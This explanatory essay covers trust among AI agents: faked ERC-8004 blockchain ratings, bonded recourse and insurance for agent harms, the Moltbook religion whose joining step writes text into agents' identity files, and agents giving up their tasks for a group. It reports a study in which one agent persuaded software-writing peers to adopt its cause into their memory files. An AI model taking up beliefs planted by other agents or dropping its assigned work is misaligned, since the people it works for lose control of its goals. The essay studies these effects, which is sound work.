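Deployed AI agents can already build a public reputation. ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It lets an agent look up a stranger before dealing with it. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those belonging to its owner or operators.

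In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and counted 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
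| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An agent's file describes what the agent does, and its service endpoint is the address where others can reach it. Most registrations lacked one or both. Some bulk registrations are innocent, because platforms create identities and hand them out to users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are active. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a second study also found many registrations but little activity.

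### Reputations for a fraction of a cent

Owners can rate their own agents by opening a new account, putting a little money in it and posting the rating from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they have dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

One rating can also have an enormous effect, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but not manipulation in general. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, lifting the average to 90 takes

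*n*(90 − *m*)/10

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, so manipulating its reputation cost no more than posting a single rating.

A signal this cheap can't separate honest agents from cheats. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of faking its reputation. Payments received don't measure what a cheat would gain from better ratings, but even a far smaller gain would cover the cost. The signal may even cost honest agents more than it costs cheats. In Spence's example, education worked as a signal because it cost the more productive workers less. Here an honest agent has to do good work and wait for customers to rate it, while a cheat can write its own reviews.

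Many reviewers seem to have done something similar. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money and grouping accounts with the same original funder. A shared funder doesn't prove that one party ran the accounts, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can share one too. But the largest groups behaved alike, giving many agents the same scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote all 29,444 ratings. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

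Xiong and colleagues did not test whether fake ratings cost anyone money, and with payments so small, perhaps few customers relied on the ratings. The registry's designers expected outside services to choose which reviewers to count, rather than the plain average to determine whom to trust, but those services have to start from the same ratings. In the laboratory experiments where gossip sustained cooperation, only agents that had met a donor could report on it.

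Charging everyone more to post a rating would not solve the problem, because it would also deter honest customers, who gain little by leaving a review. A fee of just $1 would exceed everything the median agent on Base had received. Xiong and colleagues suggest making the cost rise with a rating's influence. A reviewer might post a deposit and lose it if a dispute goes against them, or ratings might count for more when the reviewer has paid the agent more. An owner could get around the second version by paying their own agent from another account. The money would come back to the owner, as with Corbett's gifts, so the payment would not deter them.

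Owners can also sell an identity along with its ratings, because each identity is a transferable token. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "protocol identity", its entry in the registry, from its "economic identity", and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity on the blockchain. However, faking a good record costs less than six cents, so a buyer has little reason to pay much for one.

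ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks. In one planned version, checkers back their verdicts with deposits and repeat the agent's work to see if the results match. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by 13 May, and a limited search of later papers found no report of one since. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform where agents can find and pay one another, has star ratings but no insurance.

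### Bonded recourse

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes using deposits to pay for damage an agent causes while carrying out a permitted task. The agent's operator, or a third party that vouches for it, locks money in a smart contract before the agent acts.

Suppose a hospital lets a supplier's agent update its stock database. The contract specifies which records the agent may change, how to restore them, which losses are covered and how to calculate compensation. If the agent deletes too much, the system first restores a backup, and the hospital claims only for the remaining loss. Its claim includes signed records of the deletion and the repair.

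Anyone can challenge the claim within a set period by posting a bond. If nobody does, the contract pays the hospital from the operator's deposit, up to an agreed maximum. If someone challenges it, or if the records are incomplete, an arbitrator decides. A challenger who is right wins the claimant's bond, and one who is wrong loses their own. If both bonds are 100 and checking the claim costs 10, a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger is more than 55% sure the claim is false.

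Bindschaedler and colleagues tested bonded recourse mainly with simulated database faults. Permission checks and backups alone left 5,000 units of uncompensated harm, while bonded recourse left 2,470. Payouts account for only 1,198 units of that reduction, and the other 1,332 come from harmful actions that ran with permission checks and backups alone but not with bonded recourse. A conventional escrow service, in which one company holds the deposit, achieved the same result. The smart contract's advantage is that no company can refuse to pay or block a dispute, which matters if the parties don't trust the company that would hold the deposit.

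The system also depends on people watching for false claims. When nobody challenged exaggerated claims, the loss was about five times as high. Deposits can also run out if many copies of an agent make the same mistake at once. A deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen. The scheme excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers, where the harm may exceed any deposit.

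None of this shows that a bond makes agents or their operators behave better. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the prospect of losing money could not have prevented any. They also ran the contracts on a public test network, which doesn't reproduce the pressures of a market with real money at stake.

### Insured agents

A bond ties up money that an honest operator could use for something else. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that an insurer deposit the money instead. The agent pays the insurer a premium and may also have to leave a smaller deposit of its own. In return, the insurer gets access to the agent's private logs.

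A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer inspects the logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the customer can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and an independent verifier decides. If the claim is valid, the customer receives compensation from the insurer's deposit and possibly from the agent's too. If it isn't, the customer loses the bond and pays the verifier's fee.

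Hu and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, everyone can do best by behaving honestly. In the hospital swap, a cheat gains 1 and its victim loses 2. The insurer must therefore deposit at least 2 to compensate the victim, and the agent must stand to lose more than 1 in deposit and future business combined. An agent that has no future business, or whose owner can buy new insurance under another name, must deposit more than 1 itself, as it would without insurance. Insurance lets an operator deposit less only if cheating makes it harder to do business later.

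Insurance might also help customers recognise honest agents. Suppose an insurer learns from the logs that one agent cheats in 1% of deals and another in 20%. Covering a loss of 2 costs the insurer an average of 0.02 per deal for the first agent and 0.40 for the second. If premiums reflect this difference, the more honest agent pays less for coverage. If the insurer can't tell the agents apart, it has to charge both the same premium, and customers can't tell which agent is more honest from the fact that it has insurance.

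The only evidence for insured agents is this proof, which assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Hu and Chen acknowledge that reliable verification is the hard part, because agents' tasks are varied, private and often open to interpretation. They also warn that insured agents may take greater risks, and that insurers might collude with the agents they cover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes covering only violations of rules precise enough for a verifier to check. The user still has to notice the violation and file a claim, and the design doesn't deal with tampering that compromises the agent's records.

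Insurers would also need to estimate losses before setting premiums. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that earlier proposals leave this estimate to others. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, existing insurance policies already expose insurers to risks from AI agents, most of them unpriced. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposed a procedure for settling agents' transactions, covering deposits, claims and repayments, at a time when markets had no standard one. Lei and colleagues provide better evidence that deposits change agents' conduct, since sellers' deposits reduced fraud in their simulated market.

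### A religion among AI agents

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days the forum had a religion, Crustafarianism, with its own Church of Molt. New Humanist describes the religion's central idea as molting, in which an agent sheds stale information and keeps essential memories, as a lobster sheds its shell. Crustafarianism acquired tenets, rituals and scriptures and, according to its website, 1,061 adherents.

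One owner wrote on social media that their agent built a religion while they slept, and that they woke to find 43 prophets, ForkLog reports. But people create the agents on Moltbook, usually give them simple personality traits and direct them to join, according to Fortune (2026). The site's security was also so weak that people could post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people steered the agents. Many agents ran on software that woke them every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of its intervals by their average. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838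 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, 55% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between.

The account that announced the Church of Molt was in the irregular group. After a 44-hour shutdown, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li takes this as further evidence of human involvement, because owners had to reconnect their agents before the agents could post again. However, a joke can lose its appeal in a few days, and an agent may post irregularly for technical reasons. Li's description of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Li first says that every agent had to be reconnected by hand, but later attributes a rise in regular posting to agents that didn't need to be.

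*Agents in the Wild* (2026) argues the opposite, that religion on Moltbook "emerges organically", though it leaves open whether the agents shared beliefs or only reproduced patterns from their training data. It counted 153 posts in the Crustafarian community and 51 subscribers, far fewer than the adherents the website later claimed. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) suggests that the religious language may have come from prompts, coordination among agents, or both. A person probably helped found the religion, but these studies can't establish how much of what followed the agents did on their own.

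Joining the Church of Molt required very little. molteper's *Church of Molt* tells agents to run a short program and submit one verse, and lists no fee. The church had filled its 64 places for prophets but still accepted everyone else as ordinary members. OpenSkillIndex's *Aria_moltbot aria-memeothy* calls the church's requirement "proof of work", which on blockchains usually means solving a puzzle that takes many attempts, but the church's program made only a single calculation from the agent's name and the date. Joining also added text to the file that describes the agent's identity, which might affect its later behaviour. But ClawHub's *Church of Molt* tells users that they can remove the text, and another agent would have no easy way of knowing whether they had.

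Crustafarianism therefore has many of the outward features of a religion but none of the conditions needed to test why religions demand sacrifice. Joining was too easy to deter free riders, who had little to gain anyway because the church's texts were public. The club model also assumes that members give up other activities, which the church didn't require. Writing a verse isn't a credibility-enhancing display, because a language model can write one just as easily without believing it. All three accounts would be compatible with the church either growing or disappearing.

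Ideas can also spread between agents without any sacrifice. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group of six a prompt to promote a cause, such as whale welfare, while the others were supposed to be writing software. In some runs, the others took up the cause after exchanging messages and recorded it in their memory files. Agents whose instructions included a brief warning almost never did. If agents adopt beliefs from messages alone unless someone warns them, a religion could spread among them without the costly displays that Henrich's account requires.

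A useful test would start with a group that has something worth protecting, such as a shared library of working code. The group could require applicants to give up computing time they need for their own tasks, and researchers could vary the amount and compare who joins and contributes.

### Sacrifice without an audience

In July 2026, some AI agents gave up their own runs to help a group of other agents, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026).

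This sacrifice may not have been a signal. A signal works only if observers notice it, but a sacrifice that provides useful information can benefit a group even if nobody learns who made it. An agent whose run has ended also can't benefit from the trust or help that a signal might earn, although copies of the same model could benefit if other agents responded by trusting them. To test whether such a sacrifice works as a signal, researchers would need to compare visible sacrifices with equally useful hidden ones and measure whether observers treated the agent's copies differently.

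The agents may also not have experienced the sacrifice as a cost, since how strongly an agent tries to finish its own task depends on its training and instructions. Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three explanations, all of them hypotheses:

- Training made the agents agreeable, so they gave in when other agents pressed them.
- The agents reproduced patterns of solidarity and self-sacrifice found in human writing.
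- Training rewarded agents for a group's results, so they learned to give up individual success when the group would benefit.

The third explanation requires no trust between agents. Suppose training rewards five agents for the total number of tasks they complete. One agent has a 30% chance of completing its own task, but it can raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points if it stops. The group would then lose 0.3 expected successes and gain 0.4, so training would favour stopping.

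The explanations also predict different behaviour. If the agents were only being agreeable, they should make sacrifices when others press them, even if the group gains little. If they had learned to pursue group rewards, they should respond more to the size of the benefit and sometimes make sacrifices without being asked. If they were imitating human writing, models with no training in groups should sometimes make sacrifices too, though this explanation is harder to isolate.
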